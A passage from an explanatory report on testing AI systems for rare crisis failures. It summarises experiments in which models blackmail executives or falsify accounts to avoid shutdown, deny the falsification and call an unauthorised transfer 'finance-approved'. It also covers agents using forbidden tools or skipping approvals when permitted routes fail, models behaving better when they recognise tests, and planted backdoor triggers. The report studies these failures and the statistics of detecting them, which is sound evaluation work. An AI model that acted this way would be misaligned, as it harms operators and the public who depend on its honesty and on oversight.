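| 2024 | Loss | 4 (1) | 2 (2) | 4 (3) | 4 (3) |

All 40 reports for profitable years were correct, so the models could do the work. Of the 60 reports for loss years, 31 contained a false profit. When Lu and colleagues asked the models about the changes, every model except GLM-4.5 denied having altered the accounts, even when shown the evidence. Adding a simple warning to the instructions had a limited effect.

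An evaluator who tested these agents only on profitable years would have found nothing wrong. But there were only 20 runs, and a model that has lied about one year has a reason to lie about the next, so the 60 reports are not independent tests. The threat was also in the instructions throughout, so a loss year both made the threat relevant and gave the agent bad news to report. A fairer test of the threat would compare loss years with and without it.

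The same team built SurvivalBench, a benchmark of 1,000 short scenarios across 20 fields of work. In each, an AI system faces a crisis such as bankruptcy or a more efficient competitor. The model must choose between an ethical action that may lead to its shutdown and a harmful one that protects it. It must also write "superficial" thoughts for the user and "inner" thoughts that stay hidden and supposedly guide its actions. It makes a choice in each set of thoughts.

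Some models picked the harmful option far more often in their inner thoughts than in their superficial ones. GPT-5-Chat picked it in 92.7% of its inner thoughts and 0.9% of its superficial ones, and Grok-4 in 68.2% and 2.7%. Claude Opus 4.1 stayed below 3% in both but refused to answer about a third of the time.

These figures are weak evidence of what the models would do in a crisis. Asking a model for a secret thought that differs from its public one encourages it to write a character with something to hide. One of the smaller Qwen3 models showed the opposite pattern, with 25.3% harmful choices in its superficial thoughts and 1.3% in its inner ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that inner thoughts reveal a model's real intentions. The forced choice also excludes telling someone about the problem, which is what a sensible assistant would usually do. The financial experiment is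 better evidence because the agents had to carry out the falsification themselves.

Lu and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. They used a persona vector, a direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to a character trait, in this case self-preservation. Stronger self-preservation by this measure was associated with more harmful choices, and adjusting the activations along the vector changed how often the models made them. This suggests that the choices depend on something measurable inside the model, but it does not establish that a model has a lasting wish to survive, since the vector could represent a story about an AI that wants to survive.

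### Blackmail to avoid replacement

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models control of email accounts at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs. Models almost never did so when they faced neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict with their assigned goal.

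Lynch and colleagues deliberately left the models few options besides failing or causing harm, so their scenario also combines a threat with a lack of alternatives. The scenario was rather theatrical. When they prompted Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested.

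Anthropic has since reported that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards never resort to blackmail in this evaluation. That is an improvement on this test, but the scenario was already famous by then, and a model can learn to handle a familiar scenario without becoming safer in unfamiliar ones. *AM-Bench* (2026) uses a wider range of scenarios, covering seven industries and five kinds of threat. Its results suggest that such behaviour is more common, and varies more between models, than studies of a single scenario indicate.

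Most models in *AM-Bench* showed the behaviour most reliably when they faced both a threat and an opportunity. Some models took a harmful opportunity without fully working out the situation or justifying what they did, so a monitor that looks for signs of a plan in a model's reasoning could miss some cases.

### High stakes compared with blocked options

To find out what drives these failures, an experiment has to change one condition at a time. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, using three tasks and seven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In one task, the model filled in an official record from given facts and could falsify it. In another, it answered exam questions and could deliberately get the dangerous ones wrong. The third task, the closest to an emergency, gave the model a simulated job in biology, chemistry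 or cybersecurity, a normal tool for doing it and a risky tool that the prompt warned against. The risky tool only recorded the call and ended the run.

Each comparison changed one condition and kept the model and scenario the same. Qi and colleagues grouped the conditions under three terms from criminology: pressure, which changes what there is to gain or lose; opportunity, which concerns which routes are open; and rationalisation, which supplies a reason or authorisation for breaking the rule.

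To vary opportunity, they changed what happened when the model called the normal tool. In one version, the tool made the model wait and then worked on a retry; in the other, it never worked. The model met an obstacle in both versions, so the difference was whether the model could get past it.

Testing seven models in three scenarios gave 21 comparisons, with 91 to 102 runs of each version. Permanent failure of the normal tool raised use of the risky one in 18 comparisons and lowered it in none. In the other three, all in chemistry, the models never used the risky tool in either version. DeepSeek V4 Flash had one of the largest increases in cybersecurity, from no uses to 42 in 102 runs. All 42 came after the normal tool had returned a failure.

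The count of 18 is a little high. In three of the cybersecurity comparisons, the models often used the risky tool without trying the normal one, so the normal tool's failure can't explain those uses. The tool list in that scenario described the risky tool as for use under an authorised change request, which the models may have taken as permission. Counting only uses that followed an explicit failure message gives 14 increases, four ties and three decreases, which is still a clear pattern.

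Adding pressure produced no such pattern. Qi and colleagues added eight kinds of pressure to the risky-tool task, including money, lost time, demands from the user and loyalty to a team. Most comparisons showed no change. When the normal tool had failed permanently, use of the risky tool fell in 43 of 168 comparisons and rose in 28. When the failure was temporary, it fell in 15 and rose in 22. Each comparison had at most six runs per condition, so many of these changes could be chance. Results were also mixed in the record-keeping task, where the samples were larger. Telling the model that its side had an interest in the outcome reduced the average rate of falsification from 36.7% to 32.5%, whereas stating a preferred outcome raised falsification more often than it lowered it.

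Giving the model a reason to break the rule had a more consistent effect. Some runs of the record-keeping task replaced the honest internal reporting rule with one that implied a false entry. The average falsification rate rose from 1.2% to 24.8%, and the rate didn't fall in any of 35 comparisons. This could matter in a real emergency, when managers often suspend normal procedures and issue hurried new ones that conflict with standing rules.

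The experiment doesn't show that stakes are harmless, for two reasons. Qi and colleagues applied pressure only through sentences in a prompt and did not calibrate its strength, so stronger pressure or pressure in another form might have a clearer effect. The version with permanent failure was also unusually harsh, because no run could finish the task and the program prompted the model to continue whenever it stopped calling tools. Some of the models might have stopped and reported the problem if that had counted as a valid ending.

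### Blocked options when the model can stop

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, found a similar pattern in a test where the model could leave the job unfinished. They gave ten models seven office-style tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a cloud service is about to slow down because its budget is running out. The model can reduce the service's usage or ask for an extension, but it also has a tool that takes credits from another team without the required approval.

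The study ran every task in eight versions, three times per model, for 1,680 runs in total. In the basic version, where the rules forbade the shortcut and the official procedure worked, the models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the official procedure could not succeed, they took the shortcut in 37 of 210. Describing the task as critical did not change the rate. Adding existential stakes to the critical version lowered the rate by half a percentage point.

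A review of the runs confirmed 83 cases in which a model took a shortcut to complete its task. In 74 of them, the model had already tried the official route. Some models then misdescribed what they had done. A Gemini model, for example, called an unauthorised transfer "finance-approved". When the official route in the budget task failed, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task incomplete, while GLM-5.1 took the other team's credits and noted that the finance department would sort it out later.

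The models differed widely. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of the violations, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 committed none in 168 runs. That result is reassuring, but only for the seven tasks tested.

In a small follow-up, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. A reminder of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, and so did an approved way to report that the route was blocked. Most of the remaining violations came from the budget task, where the forbidden transfer would solve the problem immediately. An operator can add a reporting option without access to the model's weights.

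Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues raised the stakes only in versions where the official procedure still worked, which limits how far their result on stakes applies to emergencies. A model that can finish a task easily and honestly has little reason to break the rules, however important the task is. None of their eight versions combined critical stakes with a blocked procedure, as a real crisis often would.

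### Rules that drop out of the model's context

A third experiment did combine pressure with other conditions. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran five agents in a test environment they built, called FORGE, and varied three things independently. Some runs added urgency, such as an imminent release window. Some offered a tool for an action that the rules forbade. In some, the program replaced the agent's record of the task so far with a summary that left out the prohibitions. Agents often work from summaries because a long task can produce more text than a model can take in at once.

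Agents without the forbidden tool never broke the rules, because they had no means of doing so. Agents with the tool broke them in 9% of runs when the rules were still in view and in 55% when the rules were missing. Urgency raised the overall violation rate only from 14.5% to 17.7%, but raised it from 49.3% to 60.7% when the tool was available and the rules were missing. That last increase is an average across models. The rate rose about 27 points for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna and fell about 7 for minimax-m2.7.

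The experiment by Ying and colleagues is the best evidence that urgency can make an existing weakness worse. Qi and colleagues added pressure when a tool was permanently broken, and violations fell more often than they rose. The two results may not conflict, because Ying and colleagues always kept a permitted route open. Their experiment is therefore about forgotten rules rather than blocked options.

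Restoring the rules almost completely solved the problem. In ten further types of task, all of them urgent and involving a forbidden tool, agents broke the rules in 62% of 250 runs when the summary omitted the rules, and in none of 250 runs when the agents could still see them. Agents given a summary that kept the rules broke them no more often than agents given the full record.

When a model breaks a rule, the outcome is the same for whoever relies on the system, even if the model can no longer see the rule. In one of the tasks, an agent has to prepare to restore an earlier version of a company's software, then wait for approval. The shortened record kept the goal but left out the approval step, and the agents went ahead without approval every time. Similarly, a human operator must confirm each step the invented grid assistant takes. An ordinary request might take a few hundred words, whereas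 an emergency could produce hours of alarms, readings and notes. The emergency is therefore more likely to set off the summarising, although nobody seems to have tested this in a simulated crisis.

### Pressure that builds up during a task

In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) use "pressure" to mean a conflict that grows during a task as acceptable options run out and the consequences of failure get worse. They argue that this pressure leads agents to give up safety rules to finish their work, and that better reasoning can speed this up because the model produces more convincing excuses. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that pressure has mixed effects, because that finding is about a different kind of pressure.

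They describe three sources of it. The first is a shortage of time or money. The second is failing tools, missing information or a rigid rule that no longer suits the situation. The third is users who plead, issue urgent demands or point to a forbidden shortcut. In Qi and colleagues' terms, most of these would be changes in opportunity, because they affect what the agent can do and not only what it hears about the stakes. For example, a real deadline may leave the agent too little time for a required safety check, while a sentence about an approaching deadline leaves it with all its options.

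The disagreement is partly about a word, but Jiang and Tang also claim that the effect accumulates. In their preliminary experiment, an agent had to plan travel within constraints such as a budget and rules about rooms. In one version, they stretched the task to more than 50 steps without corrective feedback. In another, they made the agent's tools return temporary errors and incomplete answers. Both changes reduced the share of constraints that the agents met, with a larger drop for the user's explicit requirements than for common-sense ones.

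This could mean that the agents weighed safety against success and chose success, or only that they lost track of details in a long and messy task, which would be a failure of competence. A reminder of the rules helps an agent that has lost track of them but may do little for one that has decided to override them. The main tests that Jiang and Tang designed are closer to their theory. In one, company policy forbids flights, but only a flight would meet the user's deadline, so the right response is to refuse. This is again a blocked option, and it is blocked from the start of the task.

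A direct test of accumulation would block the same route early in some runs and late in others, while keeping everything else equal. None of these experiments did that. If Jiang and Tang are right, a short drill would underestimate how badly an agent behaves in the tenth hour of an emergency.

### The features of a crisis most likely to cause failure

Someone assessing the grid assistant would first look for a permitted route that an emergency could close. For example, the operator who must confirm each step may not answer, or the usual switching tool may return errors while a manual override still works. Waymo's cars stood still when their remote helpers were too busy to answer, but an agent with more freedom might skip the confirmation. The evidence for this kind of failure comes from two separate experiments with different tasks and mostly different models.

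Lost rules have an even larger measured effect, but only one set of experiments has shown it, and the link to emergencies is an inference. The link is also an inference for emergency instructions that conflict with standing rules. Qi and colleagues found a consistent effect when they changed the rule a model was following, but the tasks were routine paperwork.

The evidence on deadlines is only suggestive. Payne's results for GPT-5.2 are striking, but the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, and the deadlines closed off the losing side's alternatives. Threats to the model itself have produced some of the highest rates of misconduct, but they may be less relevant to the grid, because a blackout does not usually put the control-room software at risk of being replaced. They would be more relevant if the vendor or the operator had told the assistant that it would be removed for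 performing poorly.

There is little evidence that describing high stakes is enough to make a model fail. Adding "this is an emergency" to a routine test is therefore a poor substitute for breaking the tools and blocking the options that an emergency would affect. High stakes may still make the other problems worse, but the experiments on this have conflicting results.

Most of these results also aren't crisis-only failures in the strict sense, which requires a failure rate several orders of magnitude higher in the crisis than elsewhere. In *Instrumental Choices*, the rate rose roughly ninefold, from about 2% to 18%. A model that breaks rules in 2% of ordinary runs would probably be noticed before any crisis. The more worrying cases are those with no failures under ordinary conditions, such as the financial agents in profitable years or DeepSeek V4 Flash when its normal tool recovered. But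 those zeros come from 40 reports and 102 runs, far too few to distinguish a model that almost never fails under ordinary conditions from one that fails once in a few hundred tries.

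## How much ordinary testing can rule out

A run of tests without a failure sets an upper limit on a model's failure rate, but only for the kind of input tested. Thousands of such tests on ordinary requests can leave the failure rate in a crisis almost unknown, while 300 realistic crisis tests without a failure can put an upper limit of about 1% on it. Some statistical methods can rule out rarer failures with the same number of tests, but they depend on failures getting worse gradually, so they don't work for a precisely planted trigger.

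### The limit from a clean run

Suppose that a model fails each test with probability *p*, and that the tests are independent. It passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, and all of *n* tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An evaluator who has seen *n* passes and no failures can ask how large *p* could be before such a clean run would be surprising. With the usual cutoff of 5%, the answer is the value of *p* for which

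(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. That limit is 1% after 300 tests without a failure and 0.1% after 3,000. DeepSeek V4 Flash's 102 runs without a forbidden tool call are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%. The financial agents' 40 correct reports are compatible with a failure rate of up to 7%.

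The 95% confidence in this limit means that a model with a failure rate above 3/*n* would pass all *n* tests less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this model's failure rate is below the limit, because that chance also depends on how good the model was likely to be before testing. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so one failure in 300 tests gives a limit of 1.6%.

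Requests within one simulated emergency may not be independent, because a model that misreads the emergency at the start may misread it throughout. If so, 30 emergencies with ten requests each count as only 30 independent tests, and the limit is 10% rather than the 1% that 300 independent requests would give.

### Random tests and crisis tests

In the invented control room, one request in 36,500 comes from a load-shedding emergency. Suppose the vendor tests the assistant on 10,000 requests drawn at random from all those it will ever receive, and finds no failures. That result puts an upper limit of 0.03% on the overall failure rate, but the sample has only a 24% chance of including even one emergency request. For a crisis that accounts for one input in a million, the chance is 1%, so a model that failed in every such crisis would pass this test about 99 times in 100.

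The overall failure rate is at least *c* × *f*, where *c* is the share of inputs that come from a crisis and *f* is the failure rate on those inputs. An upper limit of 3/*n* on the overall rate therefore limits *f* to 3/(*n* × *c*). With 10,000 tests and a crisis share of one in a million, that limit is 300, which tells us nothing about *f* because a probability can't exceed 1.

| Share of inputs from a crisis | Chance that 10,000 random tests include one | Clean random tests needed to limit *f* to 1% |
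|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Almost 100% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 36,500 (grid assistant) | 24% | 11 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 300 million |

At 200 requests a day, the grid assistant would take 150 years to receive 11 million requests.

Drawing every test from a crisis removes *c* from the calculation. Three hundred clean crisis tests limit *f* to about 1%, however rare crises are, provided that the tests represent real crises, which is hard to arrange. Even 1% may be too high for the grid operator. A real emergency produces ten requests, so a 1% failure rate would mean nearly a 10% chance of at least one bad recommendation, if the failures are independent. To show that this chance is no more than about 1% would take about 3,000 clean crisis tests.

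### Why testing alone can't show very high reliability

Aircraft engineers have faced this problem for decades, with much stricter targets. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Software that just meets this target would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years to appear on average, and one failure is too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

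Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from the debugging record. In an earlier experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers removed one bug and on 0.08% after they removed six. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the flight target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

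The other shortcut is to have several teams write the same program separately and use the majority answer. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. A short test can't show whether versions fail independently. If they fail together once in ten million hours, 100 years of testing will probably show no shared failure, even when that rate is 1,000 times what independence would predict.

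Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version of a program fails on an input, other versions are more likely to fail on it too. The same reasoning applies to AI, so a grid operator who has a second vendor's model check the first one's advice may gain least in an unfamiliar emergency, when the check matters most.

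Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what an observer with no prior opinion should expect from a program that has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. The chance that it survives a further time *t* is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*), which is one half when the two periods are equal. By this formula, the three million hours that GE's alarm software ran without failing before the 2003 blackout would have justified only even odds that it would survive another three million.

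Anyone who wants much more confidence than this must have strong grounds for it before the test. A developer's track record usually isn't enough. Under similar assumptions, a developer whose last eight releases all met the target has only a 90% chance of meeting it again. Littlewood and Strigini also mention data from several large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can introduce a new fault, so a team that retrains a model after a failed test can't assume its earlier clean results still hold.

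These arguments are less discouraging for the grid assistant, because nobody needs it to fail less than once in a billion hours. Its emergency role resembles that of a reactor's shutdown system, which acts only when something else has gone wrong. For such systems, Littlewood and Strigini suggest measuring the probability of failure on demand, which is *f*. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, even the flight target would need only about 16 days of testing. They set such systems aside because they were writing about software that acts many times a second. A language model takes longer than a tenth of a second to answer, but an evaluator can run many copies at once, so 3,000 simulated emergencies are practical.

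The main difficulty then becomes the quality of the tests rather than their number. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier argument, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that cheap computing has made very long simulated testing feasible, which has made doubts about the test equipment and the checking of answers more important. Somebody has to decide whether each of the 3,000 recommendations was right. If the checker misses a fifth of the bad ones at random, the limit rises by only a quarter. If the checker misses every recommendation that cuts off a hospital, the tests provide no information about that failure, no matter how many are run.

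Standards for safety-critical software have not resolved this problem. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding category of software, but also acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. Strigini (2025) writes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses supporting claims that accidents are very improbable are often wrong.

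### Replaying real conversations

A developer with a large stock of real conversations can use them to make random testing more realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI uses the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release, then checks the forecast by having the same model grade replies from real use.

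In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues applied the method to four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. Half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between models, the method usually predicted the direction of the change. On GPT-5.4, however, it did no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same, by the measure the team had chosen in advance. The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and the real software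 environment.

OpenAI states that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A kind of misbehaviour that nobody had listed would have to be more common than that for the method to discover it. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated search would reliably notice a new kind only if it turned up at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. After allowing for chance, this gave a threshold of about one in 35,000. The grid assistant's emergencies make up one request in 36,500, so its failures would fall just below that threshold even if it failed in every emergency. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

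Running more conversations from the log would lower these thresholds, but it wouldn't test the AI in a crisis if the log contains none. For example, a replay of five years in the control room won't include a load-shedding emergency if none happened in that time. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the bias afterwards, but this also requires risky conversations in the log. They note that world events, among other things, can make future conversations differ from past ones.

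Replay does have an advantage over an invented crisis, because the model is less likely to recognise it as a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled as tests about 5% of the real conversations and about 5% of the replayed ones, but nearly all of the traditional test material. They also extended replay to coding agents, using a language model to simulate the agents' tools. That model could see the original session, including any service failures, which helped it to reproduce them. Williams and colleagues consider this important because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour, which fits the experiments on blocked options.

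### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A single pass or fail doesn't show how likely a query is to produce a harmful reply. A language model normally picks each word partly at random, so the same query can produce a safe reply 999 times and a harmful one the next time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the behaviour in question. Even when every reply in a sample is safe, some queries can have higher elicitation probabilities than others. Jones and colleagues use the highest probabilities in the sample to estimate the highest one in a much larger set of queries.

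They convert each query's elicitation probability *p* into a score:

score = −log(−log *p*)

They then take the ten highest scores in the sample and note what share of the queries scored at least that high. In the tail, the logarithm of this share should fall roughly in a straight line as the score rises:

log(share) = *a* × score + *b*

This expectation comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Fitting *a* and *b* to the ten points and extending the line gives the score that one query in *n* will reach, which is −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*. Reversing the first formula turns that score back into a probability.

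Suppose, as an invented example, that in a sample of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁵, and the worst has a probability of 10⁻³. Going from the worst of 100 queries to the worst of 1,000 then shrinks the exponent from 5 to 3, a factor of 0.6. If the scores follow a straight line, the same factor applies to each further tenfold increase. The worst of 10,000 queries should have an exponent of 1.8, or a probability of 1.6%, and the worst of 100,000 an exponent of 1.08, or 8%. A developer who saw no bad replies in testing would therefore learn that, among 100,000 queries, some user will probably send one that gets a bad reply about 8% of the time.

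Jones and colleagues tested this on older Claude models with up to 100,000 automatically written queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They report that 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, but some missed by so much more that the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low, and so understated the risk, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell curve for the scores.

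They also forecast how often a model would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions under different instructions from a developer. The forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, and by 14 when no instruction in the sample had made the bad answer the more likely one. Forecasts are more useful in the second case, because a developer who has already seen the failure doesn't need a forecast of whether it will appear.

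The forecasts in these experiments covered at most about 1,000 times as many queries as the sample. Jones and colleagues also assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source. Extrapolating from 1,000 ordinary control-room requests would therefore give an estimate for the worst of a million ordinary requests, but not for an emergency.

### Multiplying the steps towards a rare event

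Sequential rare-event simulation splits a very unlikely event into a series of fairly likely steps. The method needs a score that measures how close an outcome is to failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula. For a series of rising levels *L*₁, *L*₂ and so on up to the failure threshold,

P(failure) = P(score ≥ *L*₁) × P(score ≥ *L*₂, given score ≥ *L*₁) × …

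Each factor might be about one in ten, which a few hundred tests can estimate well.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a prompt makes Claude Sonnet 4.6, at a high reasoning setting, produce a runaway reply, defined as one of at least 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They began with 1,000 random prompts and kept the 100 that produced the longest replies, all of at least 878 tokens. They then made small random changes to those prompts, undoing any change that brought the reply below 878 tokens. The longest tenth of the new replies had at least 1,719 tokens. Another round, starting from the prompts behind those replies, raised this threshold to 8,118. In the last set, about a third of the replies reached 20,000 tokens.

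The estimate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one prompt in 3,000. Producing this estimate took 3,700 replies. The same number of random prompts would have produced about one runaway reply, too few to estimate the rate precisely or learn much about what triggers the failure. The sequential method also gives the evaluator many failing prompts to study.

Eshra and colleagues estimated a runaway rate of 1.3% for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting. In nearly all of its runaway replies, hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance and the user received no text. That failure would matter to a grid operator waiting for a recommendation, but the experiment did not test crises. It measured excessive length and, on ten open-weight models, repetition as well, using short strings of text generated from random numbers rather than user requests. Eshra and colleagues checked four of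 their estimates against plain random sampling and found good agreement, but they did not validate the method for much rarer events.

To apply the method to the grid assistant, an evaluator would need a different score, such as how many megawatts of overload remain after the assistant's recommendation. The evaluator could then make a simulated emergency worse in small steps. If the assistant treats missing sensor readings as zero load, its advice should get worse as more sensors fail. In each round, the evaluator would keep the emergencies that led to the worst advice and vary them slightly, so the search would move towards the failure even if nobody had thought to test missing readings.

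### Gradual failures and sharp triggers

*Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) defines the score as a measure of the system's progress towards failure. A well-made backdoor may show no such progress before it triggers. Suppose someone has trained the grid assistant to wrongly advise waiting whenever five readings form a particular pattern, which appears in one input in a million. The assistant behaves normally when only four of the readings match.

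A sequential simulation would start with 1,000 inputs, almost certainly none of which would contain the pattern. Their scores would differ because some grid problems are harder than others. Matching four of the five readings doesn't change the score, so keeping the 100 worst-scoring inputs would select hard problems rather than inputs that resemble the pattern. After several rounds, the simulation would be no closer to the pattern than when it began. An evaluator who knew the pattern could define a score that measures the distance to it, but could also test the pattern directly.

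Extreme-value forecasting would be more misleading, because it would produce a number. Suppose that without the pattern, the worst query in 100 has a 10⁻¹² chance of getting the bad advice, and the worst in 1,000 has a 10⁻¹⁰ chance. Extending the line gives a chance of less than two in a million for the worst of a million queries. But a million queries have a 63% chance of including the pattern, and the assistant fails every time the pattern appears. The ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, so the line fitted to them contains no information about the backdoor.

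Other ways of measuring progress toward a failure don't necessarily help. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use a model's internal activations to judge which of many unfinished replies are heading for a failure, and devote more of the testing budget to those. On safety-related tasks, this gave more efficient and reliable estimates than plain sampling. But the method can't find a trigger in the prompt if none of the prompts contains it.

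Backdoors vary in how closely they depend on their exact trigger. In the replication of the "DEPLOYMENT" experiment, close variants of the trigger had no effect, which is the worst case for these methods. Other backdoors sometimes activate without the trigger. Among the agents that Pallakonda and colleagues built, the highest rate of misbehaviour without the trigger was 0.6% of requests, and 500 random tests would have a 95% chance of catching such an agent at least once. Ordinary testing therefore catches careless attackers, if the tester recognises the failure as more than a stray error. Planted triggers may also leave traces on related prompts, which could help a search find them, but the evidence for this comes mostly from examining models' internals.

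Failures that nobody planted can also be abrupt, like the race condition in the 2003 alarm software. Littlewood and Strigini regard this as typical of software. Engineers can be fairly confident that a bridge built for twice the expected load will hold the normal load, because its behaviour changes smoothly with the weight. Software failures usually come from particular combinations of events, so a program that passes a severe test may still fail a mild one. Language models may fail more gradually than conventional software, because the forecasts by Jones and colleagues would not have worked as well as they did if risky queries had been completely isolated from safe ones.

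### The choice of inputs

All of these failure rates depend on where the inputs come from. Eshra and colleagues generated their random prompts with the help of a small language model, and using a different one changed the results considerably. For one of Nvidia's Nemotron models, the estimated chance of a runaway reply was 54.5% with one source of prompts and 0.9% with another. Neither figure estimates how often the failure would occur in use.

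A limit from crisis tests also depends on the mix of crises tested. Suppose the grid assistant fails only in emergencies that combine a cyberattack with a heatwave, and that these make up one emergency in 1,000. Three hundred tests drawn from the full range of emergencies would miss the failure 74% of the time. If the evaluators never thought of that combination, their tests would always miss it. The 1% limit would still be correct as an average over the emergencies they tested, but an operator facing that particular crisis could not rely on it.

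For failures that nobody planted, evaluators can reduce this problem by testing each kind of emergency separately. If 300 tests, split equally among five kinds, produce no failures, they limit the failure rate to about 5% for each kind. This is weaker than a 1% limit for all five together, but more useful. No mix of emergencies represents the triggers that someone might have planted, because an attacker can choose a condition outside any published test plan.

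## Simulating a crisis and checking that the model takes it for real

A crisis simulation can expose failures that ordinary tests miss, because the evaluator can break tools, cut communications and combine faults. A simulation that finds no failures is harder to interpret, because recent models often recognise tests and some behave better when they do. A planted failure might also depend on something that no simulation can reproduce.

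### Building the simulation

An evaluator first lists the features of the crisis and gives each one a few levels. For the invented grid assistant, eight features with three levels each might look like this.

| Feature | Calm | Strained | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | None | One hour | Ten minutes |
| Stakes | One street | One district | A region with three hospitals |
| Permitted switching tool | Works | Works on a retry | Never works |
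| Operator who confirms each step | Answers at once | Answers after five minutes | Doesn't answer |
| Orders | Consistent | One is out of date | Two current orders conflict |
| Alarms per hour | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Sensor readings | Complete | A tenth missing | Half missing |
| Equipment faults | One | Two | Four at once |

Some combinations have no good solution. If the switching tool never works and the operator doesn't answer, the assistant has no permitted way to shed load, so it should report the problem and keep trying to reach someone. The evaluator must decide the right response to each scenario before seeing any answers, because a confident wrong answer can look reasonable.

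As in the experiments on blocked options, the evaluator changes one feature at a time and compares the result with a matched calm version, in this case one with the same grid, line loads and time of day. The two versions also need to be the same length. If the crisis version adds 5,000 words of alarms, the calm version needs 5,000 words of routine log entries. Otherwise the evaluator can't tell whether the model reacted to the emergency or lost track of a long document.

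Testers also need to check that the model can do the task properly outside a crisis, which Qi and colleagues call a capability reference. In their exam task, they told models to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer could help someone cause harm. Accuracy fell by 20 to 39 percentage points on hazardous questions and by less than four points on harmless ones. The same models had answered the hazardous questions without that instruction, so they could answer them but were holding back.

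For the grid assistant, a single calm version isn't quite enough, because missing readings make the problem harder as well as more alarming. The evaluator could also present the same damaged data as an untimed planning exercise. An assistant that fails this exercise lacks the skill, but if it fails only in the simulated emergency, the emergency is causing the failure.

Episodes should be long. Standard agent tests run for 10 to 20 steps, according to Jiang and Tang, while an emergency lasting several hours could take hundreds. In earlier experiments, agents lost track of their rules when the surrounding software shortened their record of the task, and a short test may end before that happens.

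The score should come mainly from what the agent did: which tools it called, in what order, and the state of the simulated grid afterwards. Jiang and Tang argue that under pressure an agent's explanations stay fluent but become a less reliable guide to how it made its decisions. What the agent reports should still count, because an agent that takes a forbidden step and reports it is less dangerous than one that hides it. Refusals and unfinished runs need their own category, because doing nothing for ten minutes in a blackout can be as harmful as giving bad advice. Qi and colleagues counted such runs as neither violations nor proper completions in their record-keeping task, which stops a model from looking safe just because it did nothing.

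### Covering the combinations

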